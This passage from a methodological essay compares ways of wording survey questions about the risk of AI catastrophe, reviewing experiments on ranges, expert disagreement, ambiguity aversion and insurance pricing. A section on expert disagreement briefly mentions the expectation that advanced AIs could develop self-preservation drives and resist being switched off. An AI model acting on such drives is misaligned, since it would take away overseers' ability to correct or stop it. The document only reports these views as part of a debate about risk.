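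Even a respondent who accepts the supposition has answered only for an agreed 10%. Applying that answer to a disputed 10% still relies on averaging the competing estimates, and asking about a single figure, however carefully, cannot show how often the resulting prediction is wrong.

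## The case for giving a range

Researchers can ask about vague odds directly, for example, "Would you accept this benefit if the chance of catastrophe were somewhere between 1% and 19%?" The answer then reflects how the respondent feels about not knowing the exact figure, so researchers don't have to predict that reaction or average the range.

A range also carries information that a single number leaves out. Suppose engineers have tested a valve thousands of times and know that it fails in 9% to 11% of emergencies, while the chance that an untried technology fails is anywhere between 1% and 19%. Both risks could be reported as 10%, and respondents who saw only that number couldn't tell which kind they were accepting. Giving the ranges lets them decide for themselves how much the difference matters.

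Ranges also fit maxmin expected utility, which uses sets of probabilities called *multiple priors*. A range defines such a set and leaves open which probabilities in it are likelier, so a researcher who gives one claims no more precision than the evidence supports. This should appeal to anyone who agrees with Gilboa and his co-authors that admitting ignorance can be better than inventing a number. The fit is imperfect, though, because the set in the theory is the respondent's own, which may not match the stated range.

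Finally, a range is more likely to be right than an exact figure, and almost any exact figure for the risk of AI catastrophe will be wrong. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviewed experiments in which people judged forecasts of global warming. People thought wide forecasts conveyed more uncertainty and were less informative than narrow ones, but a majority also thought the wide ones were more certain to be correct.

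### What a range costs in trust

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent, and survey researchers similarly worry that respondents won't believe the stated risk. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test how admitting uncertainty affects trust.

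In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the statement. The drop with the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with the range (4.58) as with the estimate alone (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the statement.

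Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled their four online experiments. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range and 0.21 with a verbal statement. In the fifth experiment, on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone.

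Some of the same researchers repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a risk to life instead of an economic statistic. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70–80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. Trust in the number fell more in South Korea. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read either the current number of daily deaths (555, range 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). The range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure. The forecast result is the most relevant here because AI catastrophe also lies in the future.

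Not all the evidence favours ranges. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier COVID-19 study in which people who saw predicted deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. Johnson and Slovic began testing invented news stories that gave ranges for environmental health risks in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1995). According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in this line of studies took the ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A small average effect can therefore hide a minority who react badly.

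AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a blog post from a group that studies the future of AI, concludes from the 2020 experiments that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty. The experiments support this mainly for ranges given with a best estimate, because nearly all the ranges they tested came with one. A survey that asks about "between 1% and 19%" gives no best estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a range alone once, in their third experiment. Readers who were told that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figures about 0.36 standard deviations less than readers who saw a single number. When the range followed the estimate of 116,000, trust hardly changed.

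These experiments also measured only trust. To see whether a range changes what people accept, researchers have to offer them something.

### Sharing data with an AI at "10% to 50%"

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment in which 610 people chose between two baskets of products on a simulated shopping site. The standard basket paid 20 coins. A basket personalised by AI paid 35, but participants who chose it handed over personal data and risked a 30-coin price rise later, when they bargained with a pricing algorithm over another product. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so participants weighed a sure gain of 30 cents against a possible loss of 60 cents.

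Half the participants read that the chance of the price rise was 30%, and the other half read only that it was between 10% and 50%. Within each half, the experimenters varied the cause of the loss. In two groups, a data leak let the algorithm charge more. One of these groups shared *preference data* (their attitudes to risk, waiting and fairness), and the other shared *sensitive data* (gender, age and income range). The third, *neutral* group also shared sensitive data, but nothing could leak, and a random lottery decided who paid a 30-coin surcharge. All three groups stood to lose the same amount with the same odds.

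| Cause of the possible loss | Chose the AI, chance given as 30% | Chose the AI, chance given as "10% to 50%" |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery surcharge (neutral) | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of sensitive data | about 50% | 34% |
| All three groups | 52% (160 of 308) | 44% (133 of 302) |

Erlei and colleagues say only that the three rates at 30% were around 50%. The totals in the last row come from the number of AI users in their bargaining analysis.

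The two groups in the neutral row differ only in how they learned the odds, so plain ambiguity aversion should show up there. If people disliked vague odds as such, fewer would have chosen the AI with the range, but slightly more did. With about 100 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a real drop of several points.

The overall fall of eight points in the last row comes entirely from the groups that faced a leak, so it doesn't show ambiguity aversion in general. In the range column, the threat of a leak cut adoption by 14 points for preference data and 22 points for sensitive data compared with the lottery. Both differences are statistically significant, but the gap between the two kinds of data could be due to chance. In the 30% column, the threat of a leak made no measurable difference.

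The *interaction* is the difference between those two effects, or how much more a leak deters people when its odds are vague. If adoption was the same in all three groups at 30%, the interaction is 14 points for preference data and 22 for sensitive data. Erlei and colleagues tested the effect of a leak separately within each column, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the interaction is about 20 points either way, so 14 points could easily be chance, and 22 is only just outside the margin. It would fall within the margin if the leak of sensitive data had lowered adoption by three points at a known 30%. The interaction is plausible, but a larger experiment is needed to test it.

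Erlei and colleagues suggest that the range made people pessimistic, so that they answered as if the chance were near 50%. At 30%, the AI basket is worth 6 coins more than the standard one on average (15 extra coins minus 30% of 30), so someone has to dislike a leak by at least 6 coins' worth to refuse it. At 40% the advantage is 3 coins, and at 50% it is zero, so any dislike of leaks is enough. In the closing questionnaire, people in the leak groups did report feeling more betrayed than those in the lottery groups, by about one point on a five-point scale. But this explanation doesn't easily fit the neutral group's choices. Nearly half its members turned down the AI even at a known 30%, when the gamble was in their favour, so many of them were cautious and pessimism should have put off more of them, but it didn't. For the explanation to hold, the range would have to make people more pessimistic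 about leaks than about lotteries.

Other results from the experiment suggest that people disliked the danger itself more than its vagueness. Participants could bid for a label that would guarantee no leak (or, in the neutral group, no surcharge) in a second round with a new platform. Those who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, although the AI basket could earn them at most 15 extra. They averaged 17.3 when they knew the odds and 18.3 when they were given the range. The threat of a leak made little difference to the prices people accepted from the algorithm. People who suffered a leak in the first round were much more likely to choose the AI in the second, but this is partly because only those who had already chosen it could suffer one.

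The experiment gives one reason to use a range. If people don't know the odds of a leak in real life, a question that gives a known 30% will overestimate adoption, since about half accepted at 30% but only 38% of the leak groups accepted the range. A survey that gives one agreed number for catastrophe risk might overestimate tolerance in the same way, because a catastrophe is more like a leak than a lottery. It would be a harm beyond money, and people would probably blame someone for it. But the experiment involved a 60-cent loss at odds centred on 30%, so applying it to catastrophes is a large extrapolation. Erlei and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence from an earlier online experiment by Sachs and Schnurr, in which people preferred not to know the chance of a privacy violation when it involved losses.

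### What the endpoints mean

"Between 1% and 19%" can mean that the lowest expert estimate was 1% and the highest 19%, that most experts' estimates fell in that range, or that all the experts agree the true chance lies in it. Respondents can't tell from the wording which is meant.

The difference matters more when opinion is spread out. Suppose that of 100 experts, 80 put the risk between 0.5% and 30%, ten put it lower, and ten put it higher, one of them at 99%. A survey could honestly report "0% to 99%" or "0.5% to 30%". In the worst-case-weight model, a mildly ambiguity-averse person who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case treats the first range as a known risk of about 59% and the second as about 18%.

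People don't distinguish well between confidence levels. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the unemployment range, roughly the difference between intervals with a 68%, 95% and 99.99% chance of containing the true figure. Participants did not see the wider ranges as clearly more uncertain. Teigen reports that software developers gave equally wide estimates of working time whether asked to be 90%, 75% or 50% confident. Whatever the confidence level, readers also tend to count any outcome inside a range as correctly predicted, even one exactly at the end, and anything just outside as a miss.

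Readers also differ over how likely they think the different values in a range are. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found this for ranges of both probabilities and quantities. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, when Dieckmann and colleagues offered people three shapes, roughly equal numbers thought that all values were equally likely or that the middle ones were likelier, and a small percentage thought the ends were likelier. The person with an 11% threshold in the smooth-model example would accept "1% to 19%" if all values were equally likely or the middle ones were likelier, but would refuse it if all the weight were on the ends. A researcher could therefore mistake a difference in how people read the range for a difference in attitude.

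People's motivations and worldviews can also affect how they read vague ranges. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found this effect in *Seeing What You Want to See*, even after accounting for people's skill with numbers. People who fear AI may well read "1% to 19%" as nearly 19%, and enthusiasts may read it as nearly 1%. Their responses to the range would then partly reflect what they already believed.

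The usual reply is to say what the ends of the range represent. A survey could state that "eight in ten experts put the chance between 1% and 19%", which turns the ends into percentiles. This helps, but the choice of percentile matters. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, told 200 students the average yearly rainfall in invented towns and a range around it, such as a 95% chance of falling within 12 inches of the average. Three narrower ranges, with chances of 90%, 75% and 60%, implied almost the same bell-shaped curve. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average (the correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%). They were more likely to imagine rainfall as too spread out or evenly spread with the widest ranges than with moderate ones like the 75% range. If this holds for risks,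 researchers should report what the middle three-quarters of experts think instead of the middle 95%.

Showing the distribution in a graph is the more promising remedy. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, simple graphs made people's interpretations more alike, and a graph that showed the correct interpretation weakened the influence of their worldviews. Giving a best estimate also led more people to see the middle values as more probable than the ends.

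### The full spread and the upper end

The complete range of expert estimates for AI, from roughly zero to 99%, is almost useless to respondents. A percentile range is more informative because it leaves out the most extreme estimates, including LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. The researcher must defend leaving them out, which is a judgement much like the choice of an averaging rule, but the wording can disclose that judgement to respondents, unlike a bare "18.4%". Trimming also narrows the range, and according to the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

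Respondents may focus on the upper end of even a trimmed range and answer as if the chance were 19%. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who took "10% to 50%" to mean 50% would have expected the AI basket to earn them nothing extra, and a cautious person would have refused it. In the neutral group, 56% chose it, so people don't automatically treat the upper end as the risk. But adoption was lower in the leak groups, which could mean that some people do when the harm feels personal.

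Researchers can also make anchoring worse by stating only one end of a range. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, whereas "less than 200" suggests a shortfall. He also describes a study in which people trusted worst-case climate forecasts less than complete ranges. "Up to 19%" and "at least 1%" would describe the same evidence about AI but probably draw different answers, so a survey should always give both ends.

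### Lopsided ranges

Respondents can disagree about the middle of a range around a small probability, a problem that is less obvious with a range like 1% to 19%. The arithmetic midpoint of "0.1% to 10%" is 5.05%, but the geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper bound. A respondent with a 3% threshold accepts the risk if they take the middle to be 1% and refuses it if they take it to be 5.05%.

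Besides using either of the two averaging rules, a person could spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. The average chance is then about 2.1%. The range fits all three readings and doesn't indicate which one the respondent should use.

This also affects the measurement of ambiguity aversion. Suppose a researcher takes 1% to be the centre of the range "0.1% to 10%" and asks people to choose between a gamble with that range of risk and one with a known 1% risk. People who take the centre to be 5.05% will prefer the known risk even if they don't mind vagueness, and the researcher will record an ambiguity premium of about four percentage points. If the known risk is 5.05% instead, people who take the centre to be 1% will prefer the range and seem to like ambiguity.

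*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* used data from 24 countries on how laypeople interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel defines these phrases with numerical ranges, but laypeople took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. If people treat ranges near zero in the same way, many will read "0.1% to 10%" as well above 1%.

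Giving a best estimate with the range solves most of this problem. The pandemic figures in the study by Kerr and colleagues were also lopsided, with a hospital risk of 17% and a range of 10% to 34%, whose midpoint is 22% and whose geometric mean is 18.4%. Readers didn't have to guess the centre, because the text gave it, and trust barely fell. But researchers hoped that giving a range would let them avoid choosing a best estimate. For AI, they would again have to decide between the 5% median and the 16.2% mean.

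Researchers could instead report the middle of expert opinion as a fact about the experts, not as the best estimate of the risk. For instance, a question could say, "Half of the experts put the chance below 1%, one in ten put it below 0.1%, and one in ten put it above 10%," and show the spread in a graph. Respondents would know what each number means and where most estimates lie, and the researchers would not have averaged anything. However, the question would also tell respondents that the experts disagree and by how much, so it would no longer describe a range on which all sources agree.

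## The case for showing that experts disagree

Researchers could also tell respondents that experts disagree: "Half of the experts say the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the other half say it is 19%. Would you accept this risk in return for this benefit?" The main argument for this expert conflict wording is that it describes the public debate about AI more accurately than a range does. A range implies that every source accepts its limits, but the people in that debate don't accept each other's limits.

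### Who says what

LeCun gave his near-zero estimate in a 2023 post on X, and Yampolskiy gave his 99% in a post there the following year. Staff at leading AI companies have since joined the argument. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that the rush to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

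Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then said that current risks were low but that future AI could "kill all humans". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported his estimate as 10% within ten years without proper safeguards, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported it as more than 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

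| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | effectively zero | existential catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger | 10%, or more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe |

A range that covered all four views would be too wide to mean anything. But the figures are less exact than the conflict wording makes them look. "At least 10%" is a lower limit, and two newsrooms reported Hubinger's figure differently. The outcomes differ too, since extinction within ten years is a narrower event than an existential catastrophe at any time. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people answering different questions, though no change of definition would reconcile LeCun's view with Yampolskiy's.

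### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI academics, engineers and safety researchers to find the source of the disagreement. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

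If this is right, the optimists and pessimists disagree about what advanced AI will be, rather than making more or less cautious guesses about the same thing. A person who sees AI as a tool therefore has little reason to settle on a compromise estimate of 10%.

Less worried experts also tended to know less about safety research. About *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, 63% of respondents knew at most the name. Among those who knew a good deal about *scalable oversight* (ways to supervise AIs more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from rejecting the arguments. The causation could also run the other way, because people who aren't worried have less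 reason to read about safety. Reading a short passage on AI barely changed respondents' views, whichever passage they got.

The survey is weaker evidence for two separate camps than the labels suggest. Experts would also tend to endorse the same statements together if their views were spread evenly from calm to alarmed. Field did not ask for probabilities, and in the 2023 survey of AI researchers the median was low and the mean much higher, which looks more like a long tail than two opposed groups. An accurate description of the dispute would therefore need more than two positions.

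### Why the wording should match the dispute

Suppose half of experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 19%. A researcher could describe this split to survey respondents or give them only the range, "between 1% and 19%". If the public would respond the same way to both wordings, the researcher loses nothing by describing the split. If the public would respond differently, only the wording that describes the split measures how people respond to the actual state of expert opinion. This argument fails if that wording causes misunderstandings that people following the real debate would not have.

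The two wordings also give readers different information. Nobody in the dispute has proposed 10%, but many readers who see the range will assume it is the most likely value. In the smooth-model example, that difference reversed the decision of someone with an 11% threshold. Disagreement also implies that at least one side is wrong, which gives people a reason to want more research before they decide.

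### Disputes and ranges side by side

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reported three studies of whether people treat disagreement as a kind of vagueness. Participants generally preferred two equally believable sources that agreed on something vague to two that contradicted each other, even though both pairs gave equivalent information. They also considered the contradictory sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, preferences split almost evenly between the two, so it is risky to assume that people will be averse to disagreement about a catastrophe.

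In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. The actuaries charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, and they charged more when there was disagreement over the probability than when the forecast was imprecise.

Whether people avoid conflicting figures may depend on whether they can compare them with a range. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a low certain payment and a higher uncertain one, and their choices did not differ when the uncertain payment came with a range or with two conflicting figures. But when they chose directly between a range and a conflict with the same figures, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) seems to describe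 an earlier version of this design. It offered $5 for certain or a chance at $5 to $120, with odds such as "25% to 75%" or one source at 25% and another at 75%.

If the same holds for AI, a poll that shows each respondent one wording may get similar answers whether it gives an agreed range or says that experts disagree. A poll that shows everyone both wordings will probably find a larger difference, but the comparison will have caused part of it. Showing one wording is closer to real life, where people don't choose between a disputed AI risk and an equally large one whose range everyone agrees on.

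### What American insurers charged

In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people who worked for US insurers to price cover for houses. Each damaged house would cost the company $100,000, and two risk-modelling firms had estimated the annual chance of damage. In the known-risk case, both firms said 1%. In the range case, both said between 0.5% and 2%. In the conflict case, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Each participant priced one fire, one flood and one hurricane risk, and saw a different case for each.

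The participants had to consider taking on a risk, as respondents in an AI survey do, rather than insuring against one, as householders do. They stated the lowest annual premium they would accept, excluding administrative costs. The table below shows the average premiums for a one-year contract, which are geometric means except in the last row.

| Hazard | Known risk | Range | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
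| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

Overall, insurers charged 25% more for the range and 30% more for the conflict than for the known risk. But this comparison is flawed. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% as the known risk because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, whereas an insurer who gives the two figures equal weight should use the arithmetic mean, 1.25%. That raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250. Adding the same 25% to the known-risk premium of $1,281 gives $1,601, almost exactly the premium for the range and 4% below the premium for the conflict. This adjustment accounts for nearly all of the apparent dislike of vagueness.

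The researchers anticipated the problem and ran a second analysis, in which they subtracted the expected loss from each premium and compared the remainders. In the accepted manuscript, they miscalculated the expected loss under ambiguity as $1,125. The published version corrects it to $1,250, which weakens the evidence.

| Extra charge compared with known risk | p-value with $1,125 | p-value with $1,250 |
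|---|---|---|
| Range, one-year contract | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Conflict, one-year contract | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Range, twenty-year contract | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Conflict, twenty-year contract | 0.048 (one-sided) | 0.264 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if insurers did not distinguish the two cases. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With the correct figure, the difference is still significant for one-year contracts but not for twenty-year ones.

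Even the one-year result assumes that insurers add a fixed sum to the expected loss, but they might instead multiply it. The ordinary average premium for the known risk was $1,632, or 1.63 times the expected loss. The same multiple of the $1,250 expected loss for the range and the conflict is $2,040, and the actual averages were only 3% higher for the range ($2,107) and 2% higher for the conflict ($2,073). More of the effect remains in the medians. The median premium was no more than the expected loss for the known risk, but it was 20% above $1,250 for the range and 54% above for the conflict. Many insurers may have used the pessimistic firm's estimate for the conflict, since the median of $1,925 is close to the $2,000 expected loss if that firm is right. The paper reports no test of the medians.

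The flaw doesn't affect the comparison between the conflict and the range, because both average 1.25%. For one-year contracts, insurers charged 4.5% more for the conflict than for the range, a difference that could easily be chance. They charged more for the conflict with floods and hurricanes, but neither difference was significant. With fires, they charged 8.3% less for the conflict, and 29.4% less for twenty-year contracts, and both differences were significant.

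Cabantous and colleagues suggest that the dislike of conflicting expert estimates shows up for floods and hurricanes because these can be catastrophic, while insurers have plenty of data on house fires. If so, the dislike would be relevant to AI. This is only a suggestion, since each figure for a single hazard is based on fewer than 30 answers.

### Extra weight for the expert who sounds sure

In two experiments from 2012, a small risk looked larger when experts agreed on a range of probabilities but not when they disagreed, and in one of the experiments disagreement made it look smaller. In the first experiment, 61 engineering students in Paris imagined that they might lose €1,000. Two experts either agreed on the chance of the loss, agreed on a range 20 percentage points wide, or disagreed, with each confidently giving a figure at opposite ends of that range. The students chose between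 the gamble and a series of certain losses, which let the researchers work out the certain loss that each student considered equally bad.

When the experts' figures centred on 10%, the average answer was €146 if both said 10%, €221 if they agreed on "0% to 20%", and €102 if one said 0% and the other 20%. The researchers converted these answers into matching probabilities, which averaged 19% for the agreed range and 6% for the disagreement. In the worst-case-weight model, a person with those averages puts a weight of 0.95 on the worst end of the range and 0.3 on the more pessimistic expert. If that person's threshold were 11%, they would refuse the risk when the experts agreed on the range and accept it when the experts disagreed.

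The researchers attributed this to how confident the experts sounded. An expert who says 0% sounds certain, while one who says 20% admits some doubt, so the students may have believed the first more. That would be a sensible way to judge evidence, and it would not show whether the students liked ambiguity.

The second experiment, in Rotterdam, tested this explanation by also asking students for their own estimate of the probability. The researchers analysed 61 students there too, after removing two who had clearly misunderstood the task. The average matching probability was 16% for the range "0% to 20%", and not measurably different from 10% when one expert said 0% and the other said 20%. The students' own estimates only faintly supported the explanation. They averaged 91% when one expert said 80% and the other said 100%, one point above the midpoint, and their average was not clearly different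 from 10% when the experts said 0% and 20%. The gap in matching probabilities between the range and the dispute appeared in both cities, but the reason for it remains uncertain.

These results make it hard to predict how people would react to LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both sound certain, at opposite ends of the scale, and neither experiment included such a pair. The losses were also hypothetical, and the students received a flat fee whatever they chose.

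In the pilot studies, the researchers asked students directly for matching probabilities, and many gave the midpoint because it was easy. A survey that measures the ambiguity premium with one direct question may find no premium for the same reason, whatever people feel about ambiguity.

### What the French public would pay

Dupont-Courtade (2012), in *Insurance demand under ambiguity and conflict for extreme risks*, put similar questions to the public instead of professionals. The analysis covered 1,472 people from a representative French sample. They imagined a windstorm that might do €100,000 of damage to a company's buildings and said whether they would buy insurance and, if so, the most they would pay. The known risk was 1.25%, so this study avoids the flaw in the American study's comparison. Everyone answered all five questions, in random order.

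| Two experts' estimates | Refused to insure | Average maximum premium, buyers only | Average, counting refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1.25% | 377 (26%) | €1,920 | €1,428 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | 386 (26%) | €1,632 | €1,204 |
| Both say 0.1% to 2.4% | 422 (29%) | €1,846 | €1,317 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | 404 (27%) | €1,763 | €1,279 |
| One says 0.1%, the other 2.4% | 468 (32%) | €1,709 | €1,166 |

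Refusals of insurance rose as expert disagreement widened. The narrower disagreement added 27 refusals to the known-risk total, and the wider one added 91. In a second scenario, about liability for pollution with a loss of €2 million, the narrower disagreement made almost no difference, but the wider one added 112 refusals. People who refuse insurance keep the risk, so on a literal reading, expert disagreement made the French public slightly more willing to live with the danger.

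The premiums support the same conclusion. Buyers offered the most when the experts agreed on 1.25%, whereas people who disliked vague odds would have paid more to escape them. Buyers offered significantly more for the narrower dispute than for the narrower range, which Dupont-Courtade interprets as aversion to conflict. With the wider figures, they offered more for the range than for the dispute, but that difference was not significant. The buyers' averages are fragile because a minority of large offers raises them. Almost 70% of buyers offered less than €1,000, which is below the expected loss. The group of buyers also changes from one row to the next. The last column avoids that problem, and the wider dispute has the lowest figure there.

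Respondents' comments also make it hard to interpret refusals as tolerance. Many people distrusted insurers. Some suspected them of exaggerating probabilities to justify higher premiums, and others expected them not to pay claims in full. Dupont-Courtade also suggests that some people found the lowest estimate most credible and treated it as zero, which would fit the results from Paris.

The American insurers charged more when experts disagreed about a risk than when the risk was known, though much of the increase came from the higher average. French buyers offered less when experts disagreed. Dupont-Courtade points to the two sides' interests, since buyers want a low price and are readier to trust the low estimate, while the party that bears the risk pays more attention to the size of the loss. People surveyed about AI risk would bear the risk, as an insurer does, but they might also be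 eager for the benefit, which could draw them to the optimists. This evidence doesn't show which influence would be stronger.

### Who gets to disagree

Showing one optimist and one pessimist suggests that opinion is evenly divided, even if nine experts in ten are on one side. Critics of news reporting call this *false balance*. A researcher can avoid it by stating the shares, which a range omits, as in "nine in ten experts say 1%, and one in ten says 19%". None of the experiments above tests whether stating the shares would help, because each used two sources with equal standing. If respondents do give extra weight to an expert who is certain, a lone confident dissenter may still count for more than a tenth of the total.

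The choice of experts matters even more. Counted as 0%, 10%, 10% and 99%, the four estimates in the first table average about 30%. Without Yampolskiy the average is 7%, and without LeCun it is 40%. A respondent with an 11% threshold who averages the figures would accept the gamble only when Yampolskiy is missing. Field's survey shows how much the type of expert could matter. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, so their average is rough, but the gap is large.

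Defenders of the conflict wording can reply that a single number or a range also depends on which experts the researcher chose, and that the conflict wording at least lets respondents see that someone chose the experts. A better reply is to report the answers of everyone who responded to a large survey instead of choosing individuals. The results would still depend on who responds. Field emailed 1,090 people, about a tenth of whom took part, and acknowledged that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

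### When disagreement looks like incompetence

When experts disagree, people may conclude that at least one of them is incompetent. If they then ignore all the estimates, the survey will measure their opinion of experts instead of how much risk they would tolerate. In the case of fires, all the American insurers considered the two modelling firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. The share who thought at least one firm had not done its work well rose from 15% to 44%.

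With hurricanes, however, disagreement hardly mattered. About as many insurers thought the firms competent when they disagreed (69%) as when they agreed on 1% (66%). More insurers found something unusual about the estimates when the firms agreed on 1% (52%) than when they disagreed (46%) or gave a range (32%), though these differences could be due to chance. Cabantous and colleagues think that insurers expect experts to agree on fires, where there are good records, but know that hurricane estimates depend on the choice of climate model.

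AI catastrophe is much more like a hurricane than a house fire in this respect, because there is no record of past cases and every estimate depends on a theory of how AI will behave. An informed respondent might therefore find it odder for experts to agree on 10% than to disagree. Most of the public doesn't know this, so a survey could include a sentence on why the experts differ, such as "Some experts expect advanced AI to remain a tool, and others expect it to develop goals of its own." But an explanation can also persuade respondents. Field's reading passages hardly changed the experts' views, but people new to the subject may be easier to influence, as the Harvard event suggests.

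The follow-up question about what chance respondents had in mind would be useful here too. In Rotterdam, the students' answers to a similar question showed that they took "0% to 20%" to mean about 10%, although they treated it like a known 16%. Suppose a respondent sees that half the experts say 1% and half say 19%, accepts the gamble, and then puts the chance at 2%. That person has sided with the optimists, so their acceptance does not show that they would tolerate a 10% risk, whether or not experts agreed on it.

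## The case for saying that the probability is unknown

A questionnaire can also leave out the figures: "Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Would you accept the danger in return for this benefit?" The researcher then doesn't have to defend an average, explain endpoints or choose experts. Defenders of this wording think the other three are flawed because they all include numbers that look like measurements when nobody has measured anything.

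### Knight and the champagne bottles

The American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this argument in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by reasoning (a fair die lands on six one time in six) or by counting past cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Many business decisions involve situations so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. Economists call uncertainty that can't be measured *Knightian uncertainty*.

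The probability of AI catastrophe is unknown. Estimating it by counting cases would require a record of how many civilisations survived, out of a few hundred that had built advanced AI. A missing record doesn't always rule out an estimate, since engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of parts, such as pumps and valves, that have failed many times. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can also be broken into steps, such as whether advanced AIs will develop goals of their own and whether people could still switch them off. Laboratory tests and real incidents provide evidence about some of these steps, but nobody knows how to turn that evidence into a failure rate for systems that don't exist yet.

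This difference is not visible when a figure is printed on a questionnaire. Weather forecasters who give a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about one in ten such days, but nobody can check Hubinger's 10% that way. A range has the same problem at its ends, because "between 1% and 19%" implies that 25% is ruled out. Naming the experts is more candid, but respondents may still treat their figures as better founded than they are.

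A follower of Savage would answer that people act on a probability whether they admit it or not. If someone would accept a known risk of up to 11% and also accepts the AI gamble, they have acted as if the danger were no worse than 11%. Knight could have agreed with much of this. He thought that business people form estimates all the time and even judge how far to trust them. He denied only that such estimates are like the champagne maker's count. So respondents still need a view about the probability, but the wording lets them use their own, and the researcher doesn't vouch for any other.

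### What pollsters ask

Leaving the number out also makes the question more like the choice people face. When voters choose between a candidate who wants to slow AI down and one who doesn't, they have no agreed probability of catastrophe and rely on worries, headlines and half-remembered figures.

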